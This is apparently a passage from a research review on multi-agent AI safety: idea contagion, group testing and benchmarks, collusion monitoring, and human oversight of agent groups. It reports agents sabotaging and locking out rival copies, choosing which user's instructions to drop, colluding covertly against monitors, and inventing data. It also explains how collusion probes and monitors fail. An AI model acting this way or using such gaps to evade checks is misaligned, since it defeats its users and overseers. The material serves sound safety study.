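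Concern for the welfare of whales, a harmless idea, spread easily. In one run, agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 left their assigned work to work on software for translating whale sounds. The belief that AI should dominate people took hold among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and two other models, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could reach the others only through one intermediary.

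A second experiment resembled the open internet, where agents meet briefly and keep only what they have written in their files. An idea can spread in such a network if each agent carrying it meets enough others. If a carrier converts one in five of the agents it meets, for example, it has to meet more than five for the number of carriers to rise. Papadopoulos and colleagues found ideas that survived ten handovers, but the content often changed. A message about American dominance became a note about how much the agents depended on Linux computers.

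A short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune, and Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. Anderson also considers the risk easy to mitigate for now, though he suspects that researchers may struggle to simulate the ideas that would actually emerge in a large group. He is more concerned about an effect studied by Weckbecker and colleagues, in which agents shift one another's attitudes through subtle associations in ordinary text. A filter would have trouble finding these associations, and an agent can hardly follow a warning about an influence it cannot detect.

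This kind of spread is harder to identify outside an experiment. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) treats the Hugging Face incident as clear evidence of it, because agents adopted goals and interpretations from messages that earlier agents had left. But nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, so many may have arrived at the same goal independently.

### The sceptical case

Someone can accept the composition argument and still think that developers should concentrate on individual agents. Many group failures consist of individual agents failing in the same way. An agent that would not cheat would have had little reason to join the OpenAI agents on their message board. Similarity among agents also makes repairs easier, because correcting a flaw in one model corrects it in every copy.

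There is good evidence that better individual agents make better groups. Shen and colleagues repeated their tests with Claude Opus 4.5, the successor to the model that showed the large gaps. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap in ethics scores between teams and single agents shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task the gap stayed at 0.142, but both teams and single agents improved by 0.213, so the new teams did better than the old single agents. The GPT models that Shen and colleagues tested showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1, for instance, scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team.

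Working together did not clearly make agents more capable either. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. For comparison, it assigned independent agents to particular parts of the code. The group running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million. But about half of the group's flaws were outside the code assigned to the independent agents. Within that code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in flaws found per token. The methods complemented each other, with only 12 flaws found by both. Anthropic still expects coordinated groups to outperform independent agents in future, and Anderson points out that real attackers gain more from working in parallel, because they can do more before anyone responds.

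Even with Opus 4.5, teams occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores in two of the consultancy tasks, which the averages hide. Safety instructions may not always help groups. In the preprint *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten agents and raised the share instructed to behave safely. This reduced an index of harmful group behaviour, such as suppressing dissent, in English but increased it in Japanese. The Japanese result did not hold for every model Fukui tried, and it concerns instructions rather than training, so it is little more than a reason to test groups in several languages.

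### What better agents would leave unsolved

Some problems would remain even if every agent were well behaved, because no agent can solve them alone. The clearest case is a harmful job split into harmless parts among several agents. An agent that sees only one part has no reason to refuse it, however good its judgement. Only someone who sees several parts together can recognise the harmful job.

Agents can also come into conflict when their instructions are incompatible. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the copies soon treated one another as saboteurs. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work. More recent models were better at making peace. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although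 the agents often locked one another out first.

In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest for the fastest program and the losers gave way. That is much better than sabotage, but it meant the agents decided which user's instructions to drop. One agent had looked for a contest that seemed neutral but that its own language would probably win. Only the people who gave the instructions, or someone with authority over them, can properly settle such a disagreement.

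Corrigibility is a more mixed case. The agents in the advertising example wait only when it benefits them. A developer could instead train an agent to wait for approval regardless of what it expects others to do. If every agent were trained this way, the whole group would wait. But getting every owner to do this is harder when the owners are rivals.

An earlier version of the off-switch paper by Agrawal and colleagues illustrates this with two countries whose agents respond to a cyber threat. Each country gets 6 if both agents wait for human approval and 3 if both act immediately. If only one waits, its country gets 2 and the other gets 4. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes because neither country gains by changing its choice alone. A country that expects the other's agent to act therefore does worse by making its own agent wait. The payoffs are invented, but the difficulty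 is familiar from arms races, and neither country can remove it by improving its own agent.

Improving each agent would make correlated failures rarer but no less correlated. If developers cut the error rate of 100 identical agents from 1% to 0.1%, all 100 would still fail together in one of every thousand cases. Owners can reduce the correlation by using different models, particularly for the agents that check others.

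Groups also have to combine information that no single member holds. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent held favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17% to 36%. More trust in a lone dissenter would help here, but more trust would have done harm in a separate test where one of an agent's four sources sometimes lied.

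No fixed level of trust is right for both situations. Anthropic notes that people manage this partly through institutions such as courts and reputations, which deter people from misleading others, and that agents do not yet have equivalents. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (Google DeepMind, 2026) adds that an agent's surroundings change once it and others like it are in use, so what it learned beforehand about whom to trust may be out of date.

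## How can agents be tested together before they are deployed?

In a multi-agent evaluation, testers put several agents in one environment and score how they affect one another and everyone else. This requires more decisions than giving a single agent a task and scoring the result. Suppose a grocery chain wants to test the agent that books its delivery slots at a shared warehouse.

The chain has to choose the agent's partners. Copies of the same agent are the easiest to arrange, but they may behave unlike a mixed group. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. The chain also has to assign roles, such as buyer or checker, and decide whether agents exchange free text, fill in forms or see only one another's bookings. The length of the run matters because an agent's decisions depend on earlier messages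 and events. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that an agent may behave quite differently after several rounds than at the start.

The scores have to describe the group. Welfare is the total or average payoff. Testers often report it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent gets the same and close to 1 when one agent gets nearly everything. Stability means a good outcome lasts over repeated rounds or survives the arrival of a hostile partner. Harm to outsiders needs a separate measure, because the rival grocers' agents that took turns in the warehouse's auctions would score well on welfare and equality if the tester ignored the warehouse's loss.

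### Too many groups to test

If there are ten agent designs and a design may appear more than once, there are 220 possible groups of three and 2,002 groups of five. The formula for groups of *k* from *n* designs is (*n* + *k* − 1)! / (*k*! (*n* − 1)!). If each of the five agents has a different role, the number of possible groups rises to 10⁵, or 100,000, because it matters which design fills which role. Giving each design two possible sets of instructions makes 20 variants and, even without roles, 42,504 groups of five.

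Even small studies can take a lot of computation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every match-up of six language models in four games, with and without rules meant to encourage cooperation. Although it ran each combination only three times and no game had more than three players, the models had to make over 50,000 decisions.

Each group also needs many runs, because language models vary their answers at random. If a group fails on average once in 1,000 runs, a tester who runs it 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. Reid and colleagues therefore advise testers to provoke rare failures. A tester can withhold a key fact from one agent, give two agents contradictory goals, break a tool halfway through a run or add an agent that malfunctions.

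### Testing in stages

No single test covers enough, so Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages, each exposing the organisation to more possible harm than the last.

The grocery chain would start by simulating the warehouse and running agents in it with the same model, instructions and tools that it plans to use. The chain can add agents until the system breaks down, or cut off their messages, and watch how errors spread. It can't use these tests to estimate how often the real system will fail, because simulations usually run for a short time, offer few tools and supply tidy information. Adding detail doesn't necessarily help, since it can make the simulation more like warehouses in general without making it match this one. The results also go out of date quickly, because rewording the instructions or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent.

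Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor. If 2% of simulated runs fail, an organization using a factor of 5 should plan for a 10% failure rate. They recommend larger factors for complex settings but give no values. The method doesn't work for failures that never occur in the simulation, because any factor multiplied by zero is zero.

The second stage is a sandbox, an isolated environment with realistic constraints. The chain could connect its agents to a copy of the real booking software and feed them old orders to test whether they can handle the software's error messages and delays. The sandbox has no real suppliers or rivals to react to what the agents do. Isolation can also fail, as it did in the Hugging Face incident.

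In the third stage, a limited pilot, the agents make real bookings at one warehouse while staff supervise them closely. This lets the chain see how real counterparties respond. But the supervision can hide problems, for example if a manager keeps cancelling duplicate orders before anyone records them as failures.

The last stage is full deployment, with monitoring for known failures and ways for people to report unknown ones. Some effects appear only at this scale. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that wide deployment can give agents collective capabilities that nobody can predict by testing the model.

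If two stages give different results, Reid and colleagues advise finding out why before moving on. Their method assumes that one organisation controls every agent. A grocer that doesn't know a rival's model and instructions has to guess at both to simulate the rival's agent. In their 2026 report on agents that cross organisational boundaries, Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation among the methodological gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to close.

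### Melting Pot and the Concordia contest

Researchers have built shared testbeds to compare agents under the same conditions. Melting Pot, released in 2021, used games in which the players' interests partly conflicted. It measured how agents trained by trial and error coped with partners they had not met in training.

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, applied this idea to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five kinds of scenario, all in text. In one, friends try to agree on a pub, which may turn out to be closed. In another, workers decide whether to strike, which raises everyone's wages only if enough of them join. Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2, and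 each team wrote the software around it. Using the same model prevented richer teams from winning by buying a better one.

The organisers limited the groups to two types. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the submitted agent were the majority and the organisers' own characters the minority, which tested whether the copies could keep cooperating when uncooperative newcomers were present. In "visitor" scenarios, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to work out the others' customs.

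The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1 in 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Scores were lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several teams reported much better results in the practice scenarios, so they may have tuned their agents to those. This is a good reason to keep test scenarios secret, but the scores are weak evidence about current agents because they come from a small 2024 model.

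### Benchmarks for current models

More recent tests use stronger models, though many of the games are simpler. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. In one-off games with no rules to encourage cooperation, the newer models nearly always defected, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. The models were following a selfish instruction, so they might act differently for a user who cares about fairness.

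Rankings also depended on the partners. In one three-player game, the model Qwen3-30B scored second best when all six models were equally common. When Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users switching to whichever models scored well, Qwen3-30B fell to second worst. A model's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which models it played against.

Adding a single bad partner to a group can be a useful test of its stability. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) added persistent defectors to groups playing a five-round prisoner's dilemma. The share of cooperative moves fell from 95% to 83% with GPT-5.5 and from 78% to 65% with GLM-4.7. These figures include the defectors' own moves, which account for part of the fall.

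*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes two of the Melting Pot games harder by hiding some of the rules. In the first, five agents earn points by collecting apples, which grow only if an agent spends time cleaning a river. The agents have to discover which tools remove which kind of waste. In the second, picked apples grow back only while others remain nearby, so agents that pick too fast destroy the orchard. The agents can't talk, but each keeps notes from one trial to the next. Each episode has five trials of up to 400 steps.

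To measure how widely a team shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues used the formula 1/Σ*s*², where *s* is each agent's share of the work. If all five agents do equal amounts, the result is 5. If one agent does 60% and the others do 10% each, it is 2.5. In teams of five copies of one model, this number fell over the trials for almost every model, because agents noticed that others were cleaning and left the cleaning to them. In the orchard game, every team ate the last apple before the trial ended. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games and were among the teams that shared the rewards most evenly.

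A mixed team, with one agent from each of five models, produced results that these tests would not have predicted. In the river game, the Claude agent kept cleaning while two others almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it had among its own copies. In the orchard game, Claude stopped holding back and wrote in one of its notes, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." The mixed team used up the orchard as quickly as the teams of other models had.

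The contrast is informative, but Guo and colleagues tested only nine of the 792 possible five-member teams of their eight models, and tested each team on only three versions of each game. One river-game episode can take 10,000 calls to the models, so testing all the teams would be expensive.

Other benchmarks test for safety failures directly. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that one project ran existing safety tests on five arrangements of agents. On RedCode, a test involving risky code, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a team with a central coordinator, so a coordinator does not automatically make a system safer. The survey also covers AgentLeak, which uses 1,000 scenarios in areas such as healthcare and finance to test whether agents leak private information. It concludes that multi-agent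 safety benchmarks cover many topics but use narrow methods: all run in sandboxes with restricted tools, and most measure only safety, so a team that did nothing useful could still score well.

### Anthropic's fantasy game

Unlike games, real projects often don't give every agent a score. To measure coordination in software work, Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based open-world fantasy game for web browsers. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic repeated the experiment with five models and three sets of instructions: one told agents to form teams, another specified the teams, and the third put one agent in charge as chief executive.

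Anthropic tracked the share of proposed code changes that the group merged into the main version, and code sharing, which measures how much of the code in an agent's files other agents wrote. Code sharing is an average across those files that gives more weight to the ones where the agent wrote more. For example, suppose an agent wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 in another, and other agents wrote the rest. Its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. An agent that works only on files it wrote alone scores 0.

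Merge rate or code sharing alone could mislead. The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but merged few of their changes, which often conflicted, and their merge rates fell steeply as groups grew. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, and left most of them unfinished. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes but hardly touched one another's files, so their merge rates alone could overstate how well they coordinated. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

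Changing the instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and speeds unsuited to human players. The two measures therefore show whether agents can work on the same code without interfering with each other, but not whether the result is good. Little code sharing isn't always a fault, since human teams also divide up files to avoid conflicts. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing a group with a single agent and, where possible, with a human team, which would show whether coordination helped.

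### What developers report

The public leaderboards that compare models include almost no tests of how agents interact. In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues searched the hundreds of benchmarks on three of these leaderboards and identified only two on multi-agent systems: Vending-Bench, in which agents run a vending-machine business, and a set of finance knowledge tests. Their count doesn't cover system cards, the documents that companies usually publish with a new model to describe how they tested it. Developers may also run group tests that they never publish, so the count is better evidence of what customers can compare than of what developers check.

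Release decisions will probably include few group tests. Goemans and colleagues note that developers' safety frameworks and many laws focus on what a model can do before release. The result of a group test also depends on the model's partners, instructions and tools, most of which the developer doesn't know in advance. Anthropic published the fantasy-game experiment, which covered models from several generations, as separate research.

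### How realistic are the tests?

Simulated partners may behave differently from real ones, especially when language models stand in for people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) placed agents in the same networks where people had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents could match people's cooperation as a group without behaving like individual people. A simulated market could likewise produce the right number of sales for the wrong reasons, then predict poorly when the tester changes a rule.

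This is less of a problem when the real partners will also be agents, since testers can often use the same models. Testers can also bring in people, as in *Agents of Chaos*. But agents may still behave differently in a real job than in a game. Reid and colleagues ask whether an agent that is greedy in a prisoner's dilemma will also be greedy in a complicated negotiation, and no game can settle that. Games are better for learning how cooperation breaks down than for estimating how often it will, as when Claude stopped sparing the apples that others would eat.

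Agents may also recognise that they are in a test and change their behaviour. In a group, one agent's guess about the test can affect all the others, as the mistaken belief about the scorer did in the Hugging Face incident. Conversely, an agent that mistakes real people for part of a test may treat them with less care.

A milder version of the problem is that agents may know a famous game from their training. Tewolde and colleagues' models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because it is simple or widely written about. Guo and colleagues draw their hidden rules from tens of millions of possibilities, which stops agents from remembering a solution but does not hide that they are playing a game. Testers can search the agents' written reasoning for signs that they suspect a test, though Reid and colleagues warn that this reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision. A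 pilot is a better check because the work is real. If agents that cooperated in the sandbox start hoarding slots in the pilot, the grocery chain has reason to distrust the sandbox result, and the hoarding affects only one warehouse.

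## What can monitoring detect, and can people act on it in time?

Testers can't try an agent in every group it will join, so operators also have to watch agents while they run. A monitoring system records what agents do, connects the records, looks for signs of harm and triggers a response. The response is useful only if it comes before most of the damage.

### From record to alarm

Suppose the grocery chain now runs 50 purchasing agents. Its monitoring starts with a log. Reid and colleagues recommend recording each agent's actions, messages, intermediate outputs and context, and how it interpreted what it received. If one agent writes "deliver Friday" and another books the wrong Friday, the chain can't tell from the messages alone where the misunderstanding began. Each entry also has to identify which running copy of an agent it describes, so the chain needs a reliable system of agent identities.

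The log must also cover shared files. In mid-2025, agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked another agent to look it up, that agent created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for it. A record of which agent had created the file, and from what source, would probably have exposed the mistake.

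Next, the system joins the entries into a graph, with a point for each agent and lines only between agents that made contact. Nobody could inspect every possible pair, since the 1,200 agents on the message board in the Hugging Face incident could form 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs. A shared folder can also be a point, with a line to each agent that reads or writes there. If all 1,200 agents use one folder, the graph needs only 1,200 lines to show this, and the folder stands out as the busiest point.

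The system then calculates signals from the graph. Some signals, such as requests per minute, describe one agent, and others compare several. A monitor that judges each agent separately can miss harm that arises only from their combined actions.

For example, suppose the agents of two rival grocers each bid in the warehouse's auctions on about half of all days. Each agent's record looks like a series of coin tosses, but exactly one of the two agents bids each day. If they were independent, the chance of this happening 20 days in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Only someone who compares the two records can notice the pattern.

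When a signal crosses a threshold, the monitoring system raises an alarm. It can also start recording in more detail, hold one action for approval, slow an agent down, cut an agent off from a channel or stop the whole group. Milder responses suit weaker evidence because they do little harm if the alarm is false.

### Detecting coordination from behaviour

A monitor can look for coordination without reading messages. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) introduces statistical tests for this and applies them to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each agent named a number, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and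 forth, so they need to settle into different roles.

One of the tests asks whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do:

*I*(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ now; *V* next)

Here *V* is the group's error, *X*ₖ is the guess of agent *k*, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive score means that the group as a whole carries information that its individual members do not. Riedl compared the scores with scores from data shuffled to break up any real pattern.

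Across 600 groups, the combined evidence for coordination was very strong. But only about 3.5% of the groups reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* below 0.05) on their own, fewer than the 5% or so expected by chance. The test can therefore show that groups of a certain kind tend to coordinate, but an operator could not have used it to decide which group to investigate.

This test can also miss agents that all do the same thing. Suppose ten agents are perfectly synchronised, so that each one's guess fully predicts whether the group's next error will be high or low. Each guess provides one bit of information, and the group's current error provides the same bit, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. Riedl acknowledges this problem and also uses tests that compare agents in pairs and groups of three.

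Even a reliable test for coordination would not distinguish harmful groups from useful ones, so an operator that shut down every group with a high score would shut down some of its best teams. In Riedl's experiment, groups were most successful when their members shared a goal and contributed different things. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) interprets this result as evidence that good coordination requires a balance of the two.

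### Reading a model's internal state

As a language model processes text, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in them. Researchers had already used probes to detect deception by single models. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to groups.

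The probes were trained on committees of four agents that had to vote for one of two options. In half of the runs, two of the agents had a private channel and instructions to steer the vote towards the worse option without revealing that they were working together. The probes learned to give colluding agents higher scores than honest ones.

The monitor then has to turn four scores into one verdict. One rule takes the highest score. Another takes the average of the two highest scores and subtracts the average of the two lowest. Scores of 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.2 give 2.8 − 0.3 = 2.5, while four similar scores give a result close to zero. With the second rule, the monitor sorts the agents' scores instead of checking every possible group of colluders. Twenty agents can form 1,048,555 groups of two or more, but a monitor can sort twenty scores instantly. However, the rule assumes the monitor knows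 how many agents are colluding.

Rose and colleagues argue that no single rule for combining an agent's scores over time is likely to be best in every case. If a colluding agent shows clear signs of collusion but only rarely, a monitor should use its highest score. If the signs are faint but constant, the average works better.

Rose and colleagues tested the probes on a blackjack game, which was very different from the committees. One agent counted cards and signalled the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. They measured performance by how often a randomly chosen collusive run scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With each of four models, the best rule scored between 0.99 and 1.

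The probes did less well on six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review or manipulating a share price. With the model Llama 3.1 70B, the best rule caught 38% of collusive runs at a threshold meant to wrongly flag 1% of honest ones. The 1% is uncertain because the test had only 36 honest runs, and a single false alarm would have been almost 3% of them.

In all these tests, the researchers had told the agents to collude, but they also tried the probes on agents that had no such instruction. Two agents reviewed each other's work, but a bug prevented them from sending enough of it for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent behaved in a way that Rose and colleagues counted as collusion. Three of the five rules did no better than guessing, and the best scored 0.73. The probes may partly have learned to recognise agents that are following an instruction to collude.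 But Rose and colleagues concede that some of the reviewing agents may just have shown poor judgement, in which case there was less collusion to find.

Only someone with access to the running model can read its activations. A grocer that rents a closed model over the internet normally can't read them, and it can't read the activations of a rival's agent at all.

### Asking another model to read the conversation

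An operator can instead ask a separate language model to look for problems in the agents' messages. This works with any agent whose messages the operator can log. To look for a new kind of problem, the operator can describe it in words instead of training a new probe.

Monitoring also misses whatever the messages don't reveal. In the blackjack game, even strong Claude models could not tell collusive games from honest ones unless they first saw examples of the kind of signalling involved. When the examples came from the committee votes instead, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 collusive games. In the experiment with faulty reviews, another Claude model found reasoning that openly mentioned the coordination in only 2 of the 229 rounds.

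The reader may also share the blind spots of the agents it checks. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using a reader from a different company would probably help, but this figure suggests its errors would still be correlated with those of the agents.

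### Why rare harm causes so many false alarms

Suppose agents exchange a million messages, ten of which are harmful, and a detector catches 99% of harmful messages but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag about 10 harmful messages and 10,000 harmless ones. If a person spends one minute on each, reviewing them all will take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks.

A second detector can filter out false alarms. If it is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first detector's, running the 10,000 false alarms through it leaves 100, while nearly all the true alarms remain. Another copy of the same model would filter out far fewer false alarms.

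A monitor can also collect evidence about the same agents over time. Rose and colleagues describe a method that starts with a score of 1. After each interaction, the monitor multiplies the score by how much more likely the new observation is if the agents are colluding than if they aren't. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α. If the agents never collude, the chance of an alarm is at most α, however long the monitor watches. To limit that chance to 1%, the threshold is 100, which seven observations that are each twice as likely under collusion would exceed (2⁷ = 128).

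This limits the false alarms for each group, but when collusion is rare, most alarms can still be false. If only one group in 100,000 colludes, a group with a score of 128 is still almost 800 times more likely to be innocent than guilty. Collusion becomes the more likely explanation only after 17 such observations, which give a score of 131,072. By then the agents may have done the damage. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested this method at scale, and real messages are rarely independent enough for such simple multiplication.

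Harm isn't always rare, though. At the height of the Hugging Face attack, over 90% of the agents active on the message board were taking part, so almost every alarm about them would have been correct. OpenAI needed an earlier warning, and an alarm on the number of new folders in its software repository could have given one on the first evening, without interpreting any messages.

### Tracing a failure back to its cause

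After a failure, an operator needs to know what to repair. Attribution means tracing an outcome back to the agents and principals that caused it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can trace failures to agents. They collected records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems and asked three experts to find the decisive error in each record, defined as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

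This was hard even for the experts, who spent 84 hours on 184 failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers. Zhang and colleagues then tested GPT-4o on the records in three ways. It read the whole record at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining record contained the mistake. The table shows how often its answers matched the experts', averaged over two types of system and over tests in which it was and wasn't given the correct answer to the original task.

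| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole record at once worked best for identifying the agent, perhaps because the model could compare all the agents' behaviour. But no method found the step much more reliably than guessing. Performance fell as the records grew longer, and in the longest, with 93 to 130 steps, almost no answers identified the correct step. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not consistently better.

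These scores come from models of 2024 and early 2025, so current models may do considerably better. The methods were also more useful across many failures than they look in the table. In one system with many recorded failures, all three correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. An operator could use this to decide which agent to improve, even though it could not trust the finding for any single failure.

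Better models can't solve every attribution problem. Reid and colleagues point out that the record may be incomplete, and that sometimes no decisive step exists. If 50 agents each order slightly too much milk, cancelling any one order would not prevent the waste, so the grocery chain can attribute it only to the whole group. The chain can still name a person in advance to answer for the group's results, subject to the law on responsibility.

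### Stopping agents automatically

An operator can often stop the harm before knowing which agent caused it, and at this point speed matters more than identifying the agent. Some agents in Anthropic's queueing test sent 30 requests a second. At that rate, an agent sends 1,800 requests in the minute a person might take to read one alarm.

A rate limit caps how often an agent can act. Like a spending limit, it applies to each agent separately, so the grocery chain's 50 agents can place 500 orders an hour if each is allowed ten. The chain can add a combined limit of, say, 100 orders an hour, but a few fast agents may then use it all and leave none for the rest. The chain therefore needs both limits, with some of the combined allowance reserved for each agent.

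A circuit breaker, such as the warehouse's freeze on new bookings when cancellations surge, depends on a well-chosen limit. If the limit is too low, the breaker will stop business in the busy week before Christmas, and if it is too high, the breaker will act too late. The warehouse also has to decide how to restart. If all the waiting agents return at once, the breaker may trip again, so it would be safer to readmit them a few at a time.

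Circuit breakers for language-model agents remain largely untested, so the case for them depends mainly on reasoning about how groups of agents behave rather than on experiments with such groups. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* lists circuit breakers among the research the foundation wants to fund, along with limits on how fast agents act and ways to keep them from acting in unison.

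Isolation cuts an agent off from the others without stopping the whole group. The operator also has to deal with what the agent left behind, such as files, messages and accounts. Clearing these away is not enough if the channel stays open. In OpenAI's case, a new message board appeared in the replacement repository.

Stopping an agent may not stop the helper agents it has started. Reid and colleagues recommend passing every shutdown order on to an agent's helpers. As a backstop, the operator can give each helper a time limit and cap how many run at once. They also advise saving the state of long tasks at intervals, so that the operator can return to the last point before something went wrong. Restoring a saved state can undo changes to a draft schedule, but it can't undo physical actions such as sending out a lorry.

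### When people have to approve actions

Requiring a person's approval is less safe than it seems, because people can review only so much. Suppose each of the chain's 50 agents asks for approval 24 times a day and a careful decision takes two minutes. Reviewing the 1,200 requests will take 40 hours a day, so the chain needs five full-time reviewers. If it employs only one, that person will have to approve most requests almost without reading them.

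Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation and warn that it can persist unnoticed until something goes wrong. Reviewers who see a long series of correct requests start to trust the system and stop checking. Repeated decisions also tire them, and over the years they may lose the knowledge needed to spot a mistake.

The remedy is to match the agents' pace to what reviewers can handle. An operator can set a maximum workload for each reviewer and slow down or pause less urgent agents when the queue grows too long. It can also use fixed rules to approve cheap, reversible actions and send people only those that are costly, unusual or hard to undo. The rules should also apply to totals, since many small orders can add up to a large sum.

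Reid and colleagues suggest that operators measure whether reviewers are still paying attention by secretly adding requests with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 18 of 20 on a quiet morning but only 11 on a busy afternoon, the workload is too high. Reid and colleagues also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, which keeps their skills in use.

Reviewers need the power to stop agents as well as comment on their actions. In the AI Village, people noticed that agents were looking for a contact list that didn't exist and repeatedly told them so. The agents kept searching, and each spent more than eight hours on it before someone ended the search.

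### What people can see and control

How quickly a person can intervene depends partly on what is on the screen. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and identified six design patterns that regulators could require:

- The screen shows the agent's reasoning, plans and actions step by step.
- The user can interrupt the agent or take over from it.
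- The agent works on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, only while the user watches.
- The user can write rules, such as which actions need approval.
- The user can read, correct and delete what the agent remembers.
- The screen shows whether the agent is working in an isolated environment, and whether that isolation is still intact.

Each pattern has limits. A step-by-step display can contain too little detail to be useful or too much to read, and the reasoning it shows may not be what led to the action. The person meant to be watching may be looking at something else. Designers of a stop button also have to decide whether an agent halfway through a payment should stop at once, finish the payment or try to reverse it.

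Feng and colleagues recommend that regulators begin with features that companies have little commercial reason to add. Many products already show an agent's reasoning because users like it, but few report the state of the isolated environment. A warning about that environment would also have mattered most in the Hugging Face incident, provided that the software could detect the leak.

These patterns mostly help a user follow her own agent. Someone responsible for hundreds of agents can't read hundreds of step-by-step displays. Reid and colleagues recommend showing overseers a picture of how information moves between agents, with tools to search, group and summarise the records. They would test it by asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished job and explain where they could have intervened. Timing the reviewers is useful because if they need an hour to understand what the agents did, they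 are unlikely to stop a failure that unfolds in ten minutes.

### Privacy and agents with other owners

More complete logs contain more private information. A full record of the purchasing agents' work would put suppliers' prices, employees' messages and perhaps customers' addresses in one place. Recording less protects privacy but leaves gaps in the record. For example, when OpenAI's ChatGPT agent is on a sensitive site, it requires the user to watch and stops taking its regular screenshots. Reviewers then have less evidence of what the agent did on the sites where a mistake could do the most harm.

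Organisations can sometimes share warning signs without sharing the underlying data. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the network that banks use to exchange payment messages, 13 banks improved their detection of fraud by sharing patterns instead of customer records. Agent owners might do the same with, for example, the typical signs of a hijacked agent. Such methods are better suited to problems that someone has already recognised than to finding a new form of coordination between two companies' agents, because the evidence of coordination may be visible only when someone compares both companies' detailed records.

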